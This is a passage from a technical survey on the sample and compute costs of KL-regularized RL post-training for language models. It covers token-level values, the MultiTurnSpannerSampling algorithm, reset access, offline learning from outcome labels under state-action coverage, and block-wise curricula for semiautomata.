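SpannerSampling treats each response as a single choice, so the number of samples it needs grows with the density ratio of the whole response. But a language model generates the response as a sequence of $H$ tokens, and a developer can stop it after any token, save the prefix and continue from there as often as needed. If a learner had an accurate score for how promising each prefix was, it could correct the base model's probabilities token by token, without needing many unlikely tokens to appear together in one draw.

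### The value of a prefix

A Markov decision process models step-by-step choice using states, the actions available in each state, and rules for the next state and the reward. In the token-level version, the state is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far), the action is the next token, and each action appends its token to the prefix. These transitions are deterministic, and the learner knows them in advance. With an outcome reward, the reward is 0 for every token except the last, where it is $r(x,y)$.

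The KL penalty also fits this description because it splits into one term per token. The decision process therefore has the same optimal policy as the original objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells, Young and colleagues, 2025) builds an online RLHF method on token-level values of this kind.

To find that policy one token at a time, work backwards from the finished response. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, set $Q_H(y)=r(y)$ and then, for each earlier position,

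$$V_h(y_{<h})=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid y_{<h})\,e^{Q_h(y_{<h},a)/\beta},\qquad Q_{h-1}(y_{<h})=V_h(y_{<h}).$$

$V_h$ is the value of a prefix before the policy chooses token $h$, and $Q_h$ is its value once a particular token has joined it. Substituting each equation into the one before it gives

$$V_h(y_{<h})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{<h}\right].$$

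The value of a prefix is thus a kind of average of the rewards of the base model's continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. It approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ grows large, and the highest reward that any continuation can earn as $\beta$ falls to zero.

Choosing one token is the original regularized problem in miniature, with $Q_h$ in place of the reward. Its solution multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $e^{Q_h/\beta}$ and rescales, and the rescaling constant is $e^{V_h/\beta}$. The per-token ratio is therefore

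$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_h\mid y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{<h})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(y_{\le h})-V_h(y_{<h})}{\beta}\right).$$

A token has a ratio above 1 if it makes the prefix more valuable, and below 1 if it makes the prefix less valuable.

Since $Q_h$ equals $V_{h+1}$, the exponents along a response are $V_2-V_1$, then $V_3-V_2$, and so on up to $r-V_H$. Everything in between cancels, and the product of all $H$ ratios is

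$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-V_1}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $V_1=\beta\log Z$, so this is the earlier formula $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The product over the first $h$ tokens gives the density ratio of that prefix, $\exp((V_{h+1}-V_1)/\beta)$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so do all the values, and no prefix can have a ratio above $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Each token with a ratio above 1 raises the value, which starts at the prompt's value $V_1$ and cannot exceed $R_{\max}$.

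In the unknown-string problem with 20 tokens and $\beta=0.072$, the empty prefix has a value of 0.05. The correct first token raises it to 0.079, each later correct token adds between 0.03 and 0.05, and the last brings it to 1. A wrong token at any point permanently drops the value to 0.

A learner that knew these values could draw a token from the base model at each position and accept it with probability equal to half the per-token ratio, which takes two draws on average. A complete response would take about 40 token draws, while rejection sampling on whole responses takes 524,288 responses. Once the values are known, the number of draws therefore depends on the token-level coverage coefficient. The obstacle in the unknown-string problem is that knowing the values amounts to knowing the string.

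### MultiTurnSpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, MultiTurnSpannerSampling (MTSS), that learns the values when they have a simple form. The learner chooses among autoregressive linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_{h,\theta}(a\mid y_{<h})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid y_{<h})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\theta_h,\phi_h(y_{<h},a)\rangle}{\beta}\right),$$

with $d$ features and a separate weight vector $\theta_h$ at each position. The theorem assumes that the optimal policy belongs to this class, a condition known as autoregressive realizability. By the formula for the per-token ratio, this is the same as assuming that differences in value between next tokens are linear in the features:

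$$Q_h(y_{<h},a)-Q_h(y_{<h},a')=\langle\theta^*_h,\;\phi_h(y_{<h},a)-\phi_h(y_{<h},a')\rangle.$$

The values themselves need not be linear, because anything that adds equally to every next token leaves the policy unchanged. MTSS therefore fixes an arbitrary anchor token and estimates how much better or worse each other token is. For every position it keeps a core-set, a small collection of saved prefixes with a next token attached. Each round has three steps:

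1. Go from the last position back to the first. At position $h$, return to each saved prefix and complete it many times with the saved next token and many times with the anchor, using the current policy for all later tokens. Score the completed responses, subtract $\beta$ times the log ratios of the later tokens, and fit $\theta_h$ by least squares to the differences between the two kinds of completion.
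2. Go from the first position to the last. Starting from the prompt and from prefixes saved at earlier positions, generate text up to position $h$ with the current policy, and try some next tokens from the base model there as well. Add to the core-set the prefix and next token whose features are least familiar, by the same measure that SpannerSampling uses.
3. If the additions were already familiar at every position, keep the current policy as the one to return.

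The fitting runs from the last position to the first because a token's value depends on how the response continues. At the last position there is no continuation, and the score differences are exactly linear apart from noise. At earlier positions, the policy that completes the response is an estimate, so the measured differences are not quite linear, which introduces error into the fit. In related problems without regularization, such errors can multiply from one position to the next until they are exponentially large.

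KL regularization keeps this from happening. The loss from continuing with a slightly wrong policy is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal one, and for softmax policies that divergence depends on the square of the error in the values. If every token's estimated value is within $e$ of the truth, the loss at one position is at most $e^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $e=0.01$, that bound is 0.0005, a twentieth of $e$. The squaring helps only when errors are small compared with $\beta$, and the full theorem requires the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ to be at most $\beta^2/4$.

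Theorem 5.1 of the paper bounds both costs. With failure probability $\delta$ and a bound $B$ on the length of the weight vectors, its full version states

$$T_{\text{data}}\le\mathrm{poly}\!\left(d,H,B,\tfrac1\beta,\tfrac1\varepsilon,\log\tfrac1\delta\right),\qquad T_{\text{comp}}\le\mathrm{poly}\!\left(C_{\text{token}},\,T_{\text{data}}\right),$$

where $C_{\text{token}}$ is the token-level coverage coefficient and $T_{\text{comp}}$ counts sampled tokens. The sequence-level coefficient appears in neither bound. When $C_{\text{token}}$ is 2 and the sequence-level coefficient is $2^H$, sampling costs that were exponential in length become polynomial. The lower bound for whole responses still stands, because the hidden response in its construction can be a single action, for which the two coefficients are equal.

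The polynomials are very large, though. Multiplying out the loop sizes in the appendix gives on the order of $d^4H^9B^4/\varepsilon$ scored responses, up to logarithms. $H^9$ alone exceeds $2^H$ until responses reach about 51 tokens. At 100 tokens, $H^9$ is $10^{18}$ and $2^H$ is about $10^{30}$. SpannerSampling's number of reward queries grows only like $d^2H^2$. Foster and colleagues call their theorem a proof of concept and expect that more effort would tighten it.

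An action in MTSS can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bounds do not depend on the number of possible actions. But longer actions make the base model more important. For single tokens, a learner could replace the base model with a uniform distribution and have a token-level coefficient no larger than the vocabulary size. There are far too many possible lemmas for a uniform distribution to work, so the learner needs a base model that generates useful ones reasonably often.

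### An additive reward with the same density ratios

As the score for the fraction of matching tokens showed, a large density ratio does not by itself make learning hard. A weighted version of that score also reproduces the per-token ratios of the unknown-string problem. Keep the 20 fair-coin tokens and the string $s$, and let position $h$ contribute $w_h$ to the final score:

$$r(y)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\mathbf{1}[y_h=s_h],\qquad w_h=\beta\ln(2^h+1).$$

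At $\beta=0.072$ the contributions rise from 0.079 at the first position to 1.0 at the last. The optimal policy now chooses each token independently, and it picks the correct one with probability

$$\frac{e^{w_h/\beta}}{1+e^{w_h/\beta}}=\frac{2^h+1}{2^h+2},$$

which matches the probabilities along the correct string in the unknown-string problem up to a negligible difference. The per-token ratios and their product are therefore the same as well.

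The two problems differ in how a mistake affects later tokens. Under the additive reward, a wrong token lowers the reward by $w_h$ but doesn't change the effect of later choices, so the difference in value between the two possible tokens at position $h$ is the same after every prefix. This difference can be described by one number per position. Its sign indicates which token is correct, and its magnitude is $w_h$. In the unknown-string problem, the next token matters only if the whole prefix is correct, so a feature map that works for every possible string needs a separate feature for each of the $2^{h-1}$ prefixes at position $h$.

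| For 20 tokens | Unknown string | Additive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest per-token ratio | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| Density ratio of the best response | 524,288 | about 524,288 |
| Numbers that describe the value differences | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Scores to find the best response, without noise | about 524,288 on average | 21 |
| Token draws per response, once the values are known | about 40 | about 40 |

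Noise changes little for the additive reward. Suppose each score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learner scores 10,000 responses from the base model. The chance that these responses include $s$ is under 1%, but a least-squares fit of the scores to the tokens still estimates each contribution with a standard error of about 0.01, which is about an eighth of the smallest contribution.

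SpannerSampling would also need few scores here, but its final policy would need around half a million base-model draws for every response. Generating token by token reduces this to about 40 token draws. The additive form makes the reward easy to learn, and the token-level policy makes the answer easy to sample. The unknown-string problem also has a token-level policy that is just as easy to sample from, but there is no efficient way to learn it.

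### Linear rewards do not guarantee linear values

In the additive example, a reward that is linear in per-token features leads to an optimal policy that is linear at every token. Foster and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general, using an example with two-token responses. The example has $\beta=1$, a vocabulary of tokens 1 and 2, and a uniform base model. The reward is 5.7 for either first token, plus another 5.7 for the second token if the response is "2, 1". This reward is linear in the features because both first tokens have the same feature vector and, at the second position, one feature marks the response "2, 1".

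The optimal policy returns "2, 1" about 99% of the time, which requires starting with token 2 about 99.3% of the time. The features do not distinguish the two possible first tokens, so an autoregressive linear softmax policy with these features must start with each half the time, whatever its weights, and can return "2, 1" at most half the time. The first token's reward is linear in its features, but its value also depends on the reward available from the second token.

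Adding one feature that separates the two first tokens would repair this example. Long responses are harder to repair, because the features of a prefix would have to predict a log-average over all its continuations. The additive reward avoids this problem only because its later contributions do not depend on earlier tokens. The restrictive part of autoregressive realizability is the linearity, since the chain rule makes every distribution over strings autoregressive. Foster and colleagues nonetheless describe the assumption as fairly minimal, because it requires only that the base policy and the optimal policy be autoregressive. For a language model, linearity means that the features at each step must already contain, in linear form, how much each next token improves the prospects of the whole response. A network may have learned such features for familiar kinds of problem, but there is less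 reason to expect them for problems it rarely solves.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) studies a different linear assumption in decision processes with deterministic transitions, like those of text. Linear Bellman completeness requires that one backward step turns any linear value function into another linear function. The value after the last position is zero, which is linear, so repeating the backward step gives linear optimal values at every position. Without regularization, this condition is thus stronger than assuming only that the optimal values are linear, and the features must still look ahead.

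### What returning to a prefix is worth

MTSS also needs reset access. Resets are easy for text, since they only require feeding the prompt and a partial response back into the model. An agent acting on a live website may not be able to reset. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) shows how much a learner loses if it can only generate complete responses from the start.

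In Rege's example, the base model's probabilities encode a hidden string. As long as the prefix matches the string, the model gives the next correct token a slightly higher probability, and after any mistake all tokens are equally likely. With binary tokens, a 60% probability for the correct token and 100 positions, a learner limited to fresh responses needs at least $1/(3\cdot0.6^{99})$ of them, or about $3\times10^{21}$, to determine the last token of the string with probability 2/3. Seeing the full next-token distribution at every position that a response visits does not lower this bound, because the informative distribution follows a prefix that the model almost never generates.

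With resets, the learner can find the string one token at a time, returning only to prefixes it has already visited. It draws the first token 461 times, keeps the token that appears more often, returns to that prefix to draw the second token 461 times, and so on. After 46,100 token draws, it has the whole string with probability at least 99%. The learner can instead compute the probability of text it writes itself, which takes $HK$ queries for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens.

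Rege then builds the same structure into KL-regularized post-training with an outcome reward. Only one response gets a reward, and it consists of a known opening, a hidden middle and one of two final tokens. The reward is large enough that the optimal policy gives this response about 80% of the time. A learner with resets reads the hidden middle from the base model's next-token probabilities, uses a single reward query to settle the final token, and then knows the exact optimal policy. With the same reward, objective and policy class, a learner that can only generate fresh responses and has a fixed number of reward queries needs a number of generations that grows exponentially with length.

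This gap depends on the base model containing the answer. In the unknown-string problem, every next-token distribution is uniform, so returning to a prefix tells the learner nothing about the string, and resets save no reward queries. The gap can also depend on how much of the next-token distribution the learner sees at a saved prefix. Rege constructs models whose most likely next token is the same after every prefix, while the useful information is in the second most likely token. A learner that sees only the top token learns nothing, but one that sees the probabilities or draws enough samples recovers the whole structure.

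### Beyond linear models

Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend fairly easily to policy classes with bounded eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering cases that its past data does not resolve. They are less sure about realistic classes such as transformers.

A reward can be easy to learn even if it is not additive. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) analyses transformers trained on the KL-regularized objective when the reward comes in levels. A response earns the contribution of level $i$ only after it has resolved all the earlier levels, and the contributions shrink with depth like $i^{-\gamma}$. In a simple binary version, where level $i$ means that the first $i$ tokens are correct, a learner can submit any string, use its score to find the first mistake, flip that token and submit again. Without noise, this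 takes at most 21 scores for 20 tokens. The value of a token depends on the whole prefix before it, as in the unknown-string problem, but here partial credit reveals how many tokens are correct before the first mistake. With noise, the number of scores needed to detect a level grows polynomially with its depth. For example, when $\gamma=1$, level 20 contributes a twentieth as much as level 1, so detecting it takes about 400 times as many scores.

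Other work applies parts of MTSS to full networks, but without its guarantee. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the language model's hidden states to compute how unfamiliar a response is, then uses this measure to reward diversity, both when selecting among samples and during reinforcement learning. The measure of novelty is still linear, as in MTSS, although the policy is nonlinear.

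*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests resets with a method called SRPO, in which the model chooses a prefix of its own reasoning and generates new continuations from it. With eight generations per prompt, the best split on most benchmarks was four fresh responses and four continuations of one saved prefix. Using all eight for continuations, from either one prefix or two, did worse on most benchmarks. This held for both OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fresh responses therefore seem to remain useful when a model must choose its own reset points, whereas MTSS scores completions of saved prefixes and adds new prefixes by a rule designed to cover the feature space.

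Guarantees for more conventional training methods still depend on coverage of whole responses. In their analysis of how training can destroy coverage, Huang and colleagues prove that the training method KimiPO can reach a given accuracy without losing coverage. Their bound on the number of updates grows with the fourth root of response coverage. If the base model finds an optimal response with probability $2^{-H}$, response coverage is $2^H$ and its fourth root is $2^{H/4}$, or about 34 million for 100 tokens at one bit each. Because this is an upper bound, training may need fewer updates in practice, but a small token-level coefficient does not lower the bound.

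## Learning from logged responses: ratios of states and ratios of histories

Offline learning tries to find a better policy $\pi$ without running it, using a fixed set of $n$ responses from a logging policy $\mu$, each with a single score for the whole response. The direct approach estimates $\pi$'s expected score by multiplying each logged score by the density ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ and averaging the results. This estimate is correct on average, but the ratio has one factor per token, so over long responses the weights vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

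### Replacing histories by states

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product when an agent moves among states and each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. A policy's average reward then depends on how often it visits each state and what it does there, but not on how it got there. They weight each logged reward by

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

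where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The weight has two factors, however long the history.

Their example is a circle with an odd number of places. The logging policy steps clockwise, say, 60% of the time and the target policy 40%, and otherwise both step counterclockwise. By symmetry, both policies visit every place equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1, and multiplying it by the action ratio gives a weight of at most 1.5. The ratio of two 100-step histories can reach $1.5^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$.

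The state ratio is usually unknown because the target policy's state visits have not been observed. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the condition that, in the long run, the target's visits to a state must equal its arrivals from other states. They fit a ratio function to the logged steps, using a second function to detect violations of this condition. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy itself. It improved as the logged trajectories got longer, while methods that weight whole histories got worse.

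The earlier toy example shows the same effect for a finite sequence of tokens. The logging policy picks A or B with equal probability, and the target picks A with probability 0.6. Suppose each token's reward depends only on the token and on whether the number of A's before it is even or odd. The state is then this parity, and half of all prefixes of a given length lead to each value. The target is in the odd state with probability 0.6 after one token, in the even state with probability 0.52 after two, and in the odd state with probability 0.504 after three. The largest ratio for a state and token together, at any length, is $1.2\times1.2=1.44$, which occurs at the second token.

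Merging histories helps here because a state ratio is an average of history ratios:

$$\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\prod_{i=1}^{h}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\;\middle|\;s_h=s,\,a_h=a\right],$$

where $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Each parity collects prefixes with many A's, whose ratios are large, and prefixes with few, whose ratios are small. If the state were the exact number of A's, merging would gain nothing. All prefixes with the same count have the same history ratio, and the state "all A's so far" would still have a ratio of $1.2^h$.

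### Recovering step rewards from a final score

The method of Liu and colleagues requires the reward of every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study logs that contain only the total reward. They assume that the total is a sum of hidden step rewards $r^*(s_h,a_h)$, and use least squares to fit a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums approximate the logged totals. They then use $\hat r$ to label every step of a second batch of logged data, and any offline algorithm that requires step rewards can run on the result.

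The danger is that errors cancel. A fitted function might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate another by 0.3, and still predict the logged totals correctly. A new policy that takes the first step but not the second would then look better than it is. Earlier analyses guarded against this by paying for the largest ratio between whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that the state-action coefficient

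$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}$$

is enough. Write $f=\hat r-r^*$ for the error at a step and $f(\tau)$ for its sum over a trajectory $\tau$. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

The reason is that, given the state at step $h$, what the logging policy did before it is independent of what it does next. If the error accumulated before a state varied with the route taken to it, the error from later steps could not cancel that variation, and the totals would be visibly wrong. So at any state that appears often in the log, the error before it and the error after it must each be nearly constant. States without this property are rare in the log, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the logging policy does.

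Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, give a shorter proof of a sharper version:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)]\big)^2\;\le\;\Big(1+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\chi^2(d^\pi_h\,\|\,d^\mu_h)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2]\;\le\;H\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

It bounds the squared mean of the error instead of the mean square, which is all that a comparison of expected rewards requires. The proof goes as follows:

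1. Let $g(s)$ be the error that the logging policy will still accumulate, on average, from state $s$ onwards.
2. Write the total error as $g(s_1)$ plus a revision at each step, $\delta_h=f(s_h,a_h)+g(s_{h+1})-g(s_h)$.
3. Under the logging policy, each revision averages zero whatever came before it. The revisions are therefore uncorrelated, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2]$ is the sum of the mean squares of $g(s_1)$ and all the revisions. A small total now forces every revision to be small.
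4. Each revision involves only one step, so moving its mean from $\mu$ to $\pi$ costs only the chi-squared divergence at that step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the steps, and the costs add where the density ratios would have multiplied.

For the toy example with parity as the state, the factor in this inequality grows by about 0.04 per token:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
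| Largest ratio of whole histories | $8\times10^7$ | $10^{79}$ |
| Average ratio of whole histories | 50 | $10^{17}$ |
| Largest state-action ratio | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Factor $1+\sum_h\chi^2$ | 5 | 41 |

When total rewards lie between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues bound the error in any policy's estimated value by a constant times $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n}$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The sharper inequality reduces $H^{3/2}$ to $H^{1/2}$. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from process labels, up to polynomial factors in length.

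*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out the polynomial. When step rewards are between 0 and 1, so that totals are between 0 and $H$, the paper's algorithm, OPAC, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy using about $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Some problems with $C_{\text{sa}}\le2$ need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The known lower bound when the learner sees every step's reward is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so at 100 steps, learning from totals alone takes about 100 times as many trajectories as that bound. OPAC is also pessimistic, in that it favors the rewards and values that make the current policy look worst among those that fit the log. The log therefore has to cover only the best policy, whereas the simpler fit-and-relabel method needs a log that covers every policy the learner might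 choose.

### When the state is the whole prefix

The proof of these guarantees requires the step rewards, the next state and the logging policy's choices to depend on the past only through the current state. For a language model, the state that meets this requirement is generally the whole prefix, as in the token-level decision process described earlier.

Then no two histories merge. The probability of reaching a given prefix and choosing a given token is the probability of the longer prefix, which at the last step is the whole response. A prefix's ratio is an average of its completions' ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them. $C_{\text{sa}}$ therefore equals the sequence-level coverage coefficient. In the toy example with 100 tokens, it rises from 1.44 to about 80 million.

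When the states are prefixes, the lemma is weaker than the cruder argument it was meant to replace, which applies Cauchy–Schwarz directly to whole responses. In the toy example at 100 tokens, the direct argument gives a factor equal to the average density ratio, which is 50. The lemma's factor, $1+\sum_h\chi^2$, is about 1,190 because it also adds the divergences of all the shorter prefixes.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they apply their lemma to DPO. Their bound replaces the trajectory coefficient of earlier analyses with $C_{\text{sa}}$, but they note that the two are essentially the same for token-level language models. They expect the replacement to help in problems such as robotics, where an arm's current position may contain all the relevant information about its earlier movements.

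Yuan and colleagues nonetheless build a training method for language models, TBRM, on the lemma. With the model's output scores read as values, its loss for a response can be written as

$$\left(V_\theta(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $V_\theta(x)$ is the model's own estimate of $\log Z(x)$. The loss is zero for the KL-regularized optimal policy by the same identity that DPO uses. It contains a log ratio but no importance weight. Any logged response can supply a term, and Yuan and colleagues prove that the method converges from data produced by any logging policy. But their bound on the number of responses contains a state-action coefficient, which for prefixes can be exponential in length.

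With four responses per prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when trained with TBRM and 28.9% when trained with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method. With one response per prompt, the model scored 24.1% with TBRM and 25.4% with PPO, another standard method. All of these runs sampled fresh responses from the current model at each step, so they show that the loss trains well but provide little evidence about learning from a fixed log.

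### Reconciling the polynomial and exponential results

In the unknown-string problem with 20 tokens, process labels that mark each token right or wrong would reveal the string $s$ after one response, while outcome labels require about a million responses on average. This seems to contradict the claim that outcome labels require only polynomially more data than process labels, but whether that result applies depends on what counts as the state.

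If the state is the position alone, a policy that always writes $s$ has a state-action ratio of only 2 at every step, since it always chooses a token that the log contains half the time. But the score is then a product of step rewards rather than a sum, equal to 1 only if every token is correct, and the lemma does not cover products. Ren and Xie prove that for all-success rewards of this kind, any offline learner may need at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8, even though transitions are deterministic and $C_{\text{sa}}\le2$. For 20 steps, that is 262,144 trajectories.

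If the state is the whole prefix, the score is again a sum over tokens, with zero for every token but the last. But $C_{\text{sa}}$ is then $2^H$, so the polynomial guarantee includes a quantity exponential in $H$. A shorter state that records only the position and whether all tokens so far are correct doesn't help either, even for someone who knows $s$ and can compute that state. It merges the failed prefixes at each position, but only one prefix of each length is still correct, so a logged response is in the "still correct" state with probability $2^{-h}$ after $h$ tokens.

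Ren and Xie use a coefficient $\kappa$ to measure how much a final score obscures differences in step rewards. For two candidate step-reward functions, it is the ratio of their squared difference, summed over steps, to the squared difference between the totals they predict, with both averaged over the log. Suppose each candidate rewards tokens that match one of two opposite binary strings of length $H$, and the logged tokens are fair coin flips. The step rewards differ at every position, but the all-success scores differ only on the two strings themselves, so $\kappa = H\cdot2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 tokens. If the score instead counts matching tokens, $\kappa$ is 1. For products and other non-additive scores, their polynomial guarantee requires $\kappa$ to be small, along with a similar coefficient for how well reward differences are preserved when the algorithm computes values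 step by step.

Outcome labels can also be exponentially worse for reasons unrelated to length. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step problems whose rewards are described by $d$ parameters. A learner that receives both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that receives only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$. The first learner succeeds by using the form of the individual reward functions, which is hidden in the sum. The paper also proves a polynomial guarantee from outcome rewards for online learners that rely on coverability over states and actions instead of the form of the reward functions. When the states are prefixes, this is again a condition on whole responses.

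### Coverage assumptions in offline RLHF

Theory for offline RLHF, where the log contains comparisons between pairs of responses, has mostly assumed coverage of whole trajectories. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) allow the reward to depend on the entire trajectory in any way, as a person's judgement of an essay might. They also prove lower bounds showing that trajectory-level coverage is necessary. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites those bounds to justify its own trajectory-level assumption, and concludes that learning from comparisons is strictly harder than offline learning from step rewards.

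This appears to conflict with Jia and colleagues, who also extend their result to comparisons and need only state-action coverage. The results probably differ because Zhan and colleagues let the logged trajectories come from any distribution, while the lemma requires a logging policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Suppose the state is the position and a log of two-token responses contains only AA and BB, in equal numbers. Each token appears half the time at each position, so the state-action ratio of any policy is at most 2. One reward function gives a point for A in first place and a point for B in second, and another gives a point for B in first place and A in second. Both score AA and BB at 1, so no amount of this data can distinguish them, yet the best response is AB under one and BA under the other. If the logging policy had chosen the two tokens independently,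 AB would have made up a quarter of the log, and its score would have shown which reward function was correct. Tokens can be correlated in this way when a log pools the outputs of several models.

Using the prefix as the state removes the difficulty, because any distribution over responses can be written as a probability for each token given the prefix before it. AB is then visibly missing from the log, and the ratio is infinite for a policy that writes AB.

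A trajectory-level condition can be less demanding than a bound on the density ratio, however. The coefficient that Zhan and colleagues use measures how wrong a candidate reward function can be about the target's responses, relative to its typical error on the logged pairs. It is at most the trajectory ratio, but can be far smaller when the candidates have a simple form. For example, if the candidates are additive rewards like the one in the earlier example, the log contains pairs of fair-coin responses, and the target always writes $s$, then the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{H/2}$. For 20 tokens, this is about 3.2, while the density ratio is about a million.

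## Splitting a long problem into blocks the model can already solve

Merging histories keeps density ratios small when a short state holds everything about the past that matters later. A short state also lets a learner split a long computation into pieces, because each piece depends only on the state at the end of the previous one. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a model on problems of length $H$ when the reference policy can solve only much shorter ones.

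### Semiautomata

The problems they study are semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. One example is a running sum modulo 7, where the state is the remainder so far. From a starting state of 2, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 lead to the states 5, 3 and 2. In general,

$$s_h=\pi^*(s_{h-1},w_h),$$

with the same rule $\pi^*$ at every step. The prompt consists of the starting state $s_0$ and the inputs $w_1,\dots,w_H$. The response lists the $H$ states in order, as a chain of thought, and only the last one counts as the answer. The learner does not know the rule, but it has a class of candidate rules that includes the right one.

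Semiautomata can also multiply permutations, check whether a string matches a regular expression, or run a linear recurrence. A semiautomaton whose state is a list of 20 numbers modulo 7 has about $8\times10^{16}$ possible states, far too many for a learner to find the right one by trying them all.

### Guessing and checking one block at a time

Divide the $H$ steps into $H/B$ blocks of $B$ steps each. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the reference policy solves any single block with reasonable probability, and they measure this with two coefficients:

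$$\frac{1}{C_{\text{seq}}(B)}=\min_x\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{every state in the block is correct}\mid x),\qquad \frac{1}{C_{\text{ans}}(B)}=\min_x\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{the end state is correct}\mid x).$$

The minimum runs over all starting states and all inputs of length $B$. Since the true rule produces the correct list of states with probability 1, $C_{\text{seq}}(B)$ is the sequence-level coverage coefficient for a single block.

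To solve a full problem in one attempt, the reference policy has to get every block right in a row. The best general bound on its coverage is therefore

$$C_{\text{seq}}(H)\le C_{\text{seq}}(B)^{H/B}.$$

If the block coefficient is 4 and there are 10 blocks, the bound is $4^{10}$, or about a million. A learner that samples complete responses may need about that many to get one correct chain.

The learner also has a verifier, which takes a starting state, a stretch of input of any length up to $H$ and a proposed end state, and checks whether that end state is correct. Rajaraman and colleagues call the resulting procedure guess-and-check. The learner samples the first block from the reference policy until the verifier accepts an end state, then starts the second block from that state, and so on. With a coefficient of 4, each block takes 4 tries on average, so ten blocks take 40. With a limit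 of 25 tries per block, the learner still has a more than 99% chance of finding all ten end states.

The verifier here acts as a coarse process reward, with one check per block instead of one per token. In the unknown-string problem with 20 tokens, adding a similar check after the tenth token would reduce the number of tries the learner needs from about a million to about 2,048, or 1,024 for each half.

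### Correct end states and correct steps

A block can reach the correct end state through incorrect steps. For example, suppose the reference policy computes a running sum modulo 2 and makes each update correctly with probability 0.9. Two mistakes cancel, so the end state is correct whenever the number of mistakes is even.

| Steps in the block | $C_{\text{ans}}$ | $C_{\text{seq}}$ |
|---|---|---|
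| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 194 |

With only two states, a random guess at the end state is correct half the time, so $C_{\text{ans}}$ levels off at 2 while $C_{\text{seq}}$ grows exponentially. When there are very many states, wrong steps rarely lead back to the right one, so the two coefficients may be close.

Guess-and-check needs only the end states, so the number of guesses depends on $C_{\text{ans}}$. But it needs the verifier for every new problem, and the goal is a model that can answer without one. Training that model requires examples of correct steps, so it also depends on $C_{\text{seq}}$.

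### How AutoLearn.RL trains a full-length model

The algorithm, AutoLearn.RL, turns the blocks of long problems into a curriculum of short ones:

1. Take a batch of full-length problems and use guess-and-check to find the end state of every block. Each block is now a short problem with a known starting state and a known answer.
2. From each long problem, select at most one block, favoring blocks on which the vote of the block models is still in doubt.
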